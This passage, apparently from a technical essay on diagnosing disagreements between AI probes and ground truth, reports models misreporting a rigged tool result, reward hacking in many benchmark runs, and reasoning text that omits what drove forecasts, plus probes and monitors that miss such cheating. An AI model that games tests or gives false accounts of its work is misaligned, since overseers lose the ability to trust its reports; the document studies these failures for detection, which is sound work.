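Engineers have used these prediction errors to diagnose faults since at least Mehra and Peschon's *An innovations approach to fault detection and diagnosis in dynamic systems* (1971). For the kind of fault studied in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026), a faulty machine's prediction errors equal those of a healthy machine plus a separate term. Engineers can use a statistical test to look for this term and identify which fault produced it. The term depends on the machine's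 past inputs, so they can choose inputs that make a suspected fault easier to detect. Someone testing a probe can likewise set up games or prompts in which a suspected bug would matter most.

For a probe with a yes-or-no quantity, the equivalent of *D* is

(*z* − *p*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the estimate and *z* is 1 or 0. Its average is 1 for a calibrated probe and higher for one that is overconfident across the board. At *p* = 0.9, a hit contributes 0.11 and a miss contributes 9, which average to 1 if nine in ten are hits. The measure becomes erratic when *p* is very close to 0 or 1.

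The correlation check is harder to apply to cards in the opponent's hand. A card often stays there for many turns, so even a perfect probe that starts out wrong about it will be wrong several times in a row.

Kalman filters also illustrate the problem with checking only selected cases against the truth. A tracking system usually discards readings with *D* above a limit, to exclude stray ones. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) showed that the average *D* of the accepted readings is then below *m* even if the filter is perfect. With two readings per step and a limit that admits 95% of valid measurements, the average is about 1.68 instead of 2. An engineer who expects 2 may conclude that the filter overestimates the noise and lower its noise setting, which makes it reject more valid readings. The paper corrects for this by dividing *D*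 by the known shrinkage factor, here 0.84. For a probe, that factor is usually unknown, which is another reason to check cases at random.

### Tools for explaining a disagreement

Once a builder knows that the system missed *z*, they have to work out why. Several recent methods can generate a possible explanation or locate the part of the log to examine.

#### Broken rules and robot failures

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tried to locate illegal moves in Othello games from Othello-GPT's activations, without training on labelled violations. They measured how far the activations moved between one game move and the next,

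*d*ₜ = ‖*h*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁‖,

and compared each distance with its usual value at that stage in 2,000 legal games. Their score for a move is high if the distances become unusually short from that move onwards, compared with the four moves before it.

The score had an AUROC of about 0.68. It did better on moves that trap no discs (0.76) than on moves to an occupied square (0.60). Cao and colleagues also tried it on the outputs of sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. The best of eight types of autoencoder reached about 0.75. The scores of legal and illegal moves still overlapped a lot, so if illegal moves are rare, most of the flagged moves will be legal. Because the score uses the three moves after the one being checked, it can't flag a move as it is made, but it could still be used to search a log for corrupted records.

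Rogers and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that mark robot failure. Of the 30 attempts in which one feature was most active, 29 failed, and the feature tended to be active when the robot had almost stopped moving near its target. They then had a vision-language model describe what was happening when such features became active, and tested how well each description predicted its feature's activity in video clips not used to write it. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features. One description scored only 0.42, so a builder should test each one separately.

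A feature can also look like a sign of failure because it responds to a hard task. The robot succeeded in only 12% of attempts at putting two moka pots on a stove, so any feature specific to that task would correlate with failure. The feature with 29 failures is better evidence because those failures came from four tasks.

#### Forecasts that change without explanation

A language model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tests this by deleting one news article at a time from a forecasting model's prompt. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the forecast moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have between two runs on the same prompt.

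The researchers also had a probe that estimated whether the forecast would be correct. In the 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. Across all 1,792 cases, including 489 in which they inserted a fake article, the figure was 83.6%. The size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the forecast's shift, compared with 0.215 for the change in the reasoning text. These correlations aren't fully comparable because the one for the text covers only the deletions.

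Deleting articles is probably more useful than the probe for diagnosing a bad forecast. It shows which article mattered, and the change in the forecast is visible without reading activations. The probe adds evidence that the model's internal state also changed when its reasoning did not.

The researchers also forced a larger version of the model to answer without reasoning. On 67% of test questions, its immediate answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among the candidates to which the model gave some probability. This suggests that most such errors arise before the written reasoning begins, so reading the reasoning may not reveal the mistake.

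#### Descriptions of activations in words

A probe answers only the question its builder thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a more open-ended tool at Anthropic. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short text, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover *h* from the text alone. They trained both to minimise the average of

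‖*h* − *R*(text)‖²,

where *R* is the reconstructor. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in this objective requires readable text, so the researchers first trained both models on readable descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these by imagining what a language model would be processing as it read a passage.

The tool helped the researchers trace one bug to its source. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model began to use it, as if the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. The researchers suspected training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

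In another case, they asked the model to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result, and a separate method that traces influences inside the network supported this. The reply gives the correct sum but is a false report of what the tool returned, so whether it counts as an error depends on how the builder defines *z*.

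The descriptions often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. The verbaliser may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain, so its suggestions are best treated as hypotheses to test. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, which makes the tool impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of text. It is better suited to a few puzzling disagreements than to a whole log.

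#### When probe and monitor differ on cheating

Sometimes a builder has two detectors but no ground truth. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire examined three open models on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. It also used the difference of class means on simple, artificial coding examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies reward hacking. According to Goodfire, its probes catch cases that language models miss when monitoring the written reasoning.

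A run that only the probe flags could be a hack that the monitor missed or a false alarm. Someone has to examine the run to find out which, for example by comparing the submitted code with a published solution that the model may have memorised. They also need to compare the share of flagged runs that contain a hack with the share among all runs. If half of all runs contain a hack, flags raised at random would be right half the time.

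The number of false alarms also depends on how reward hacking is defined. Goodfire's examples range from copying a remembered solution to reasoning about hidden tests, and a reviewer who counts only the copying would call many of the probe's other flags false alarms.

A probe may be unnecessary if a program can verify a reward hack from the output. The forum post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports that the hacks in such a setting were often simple and obvious. Subtler hacks, for which a probe would have been most useful, almost never appeared during training.
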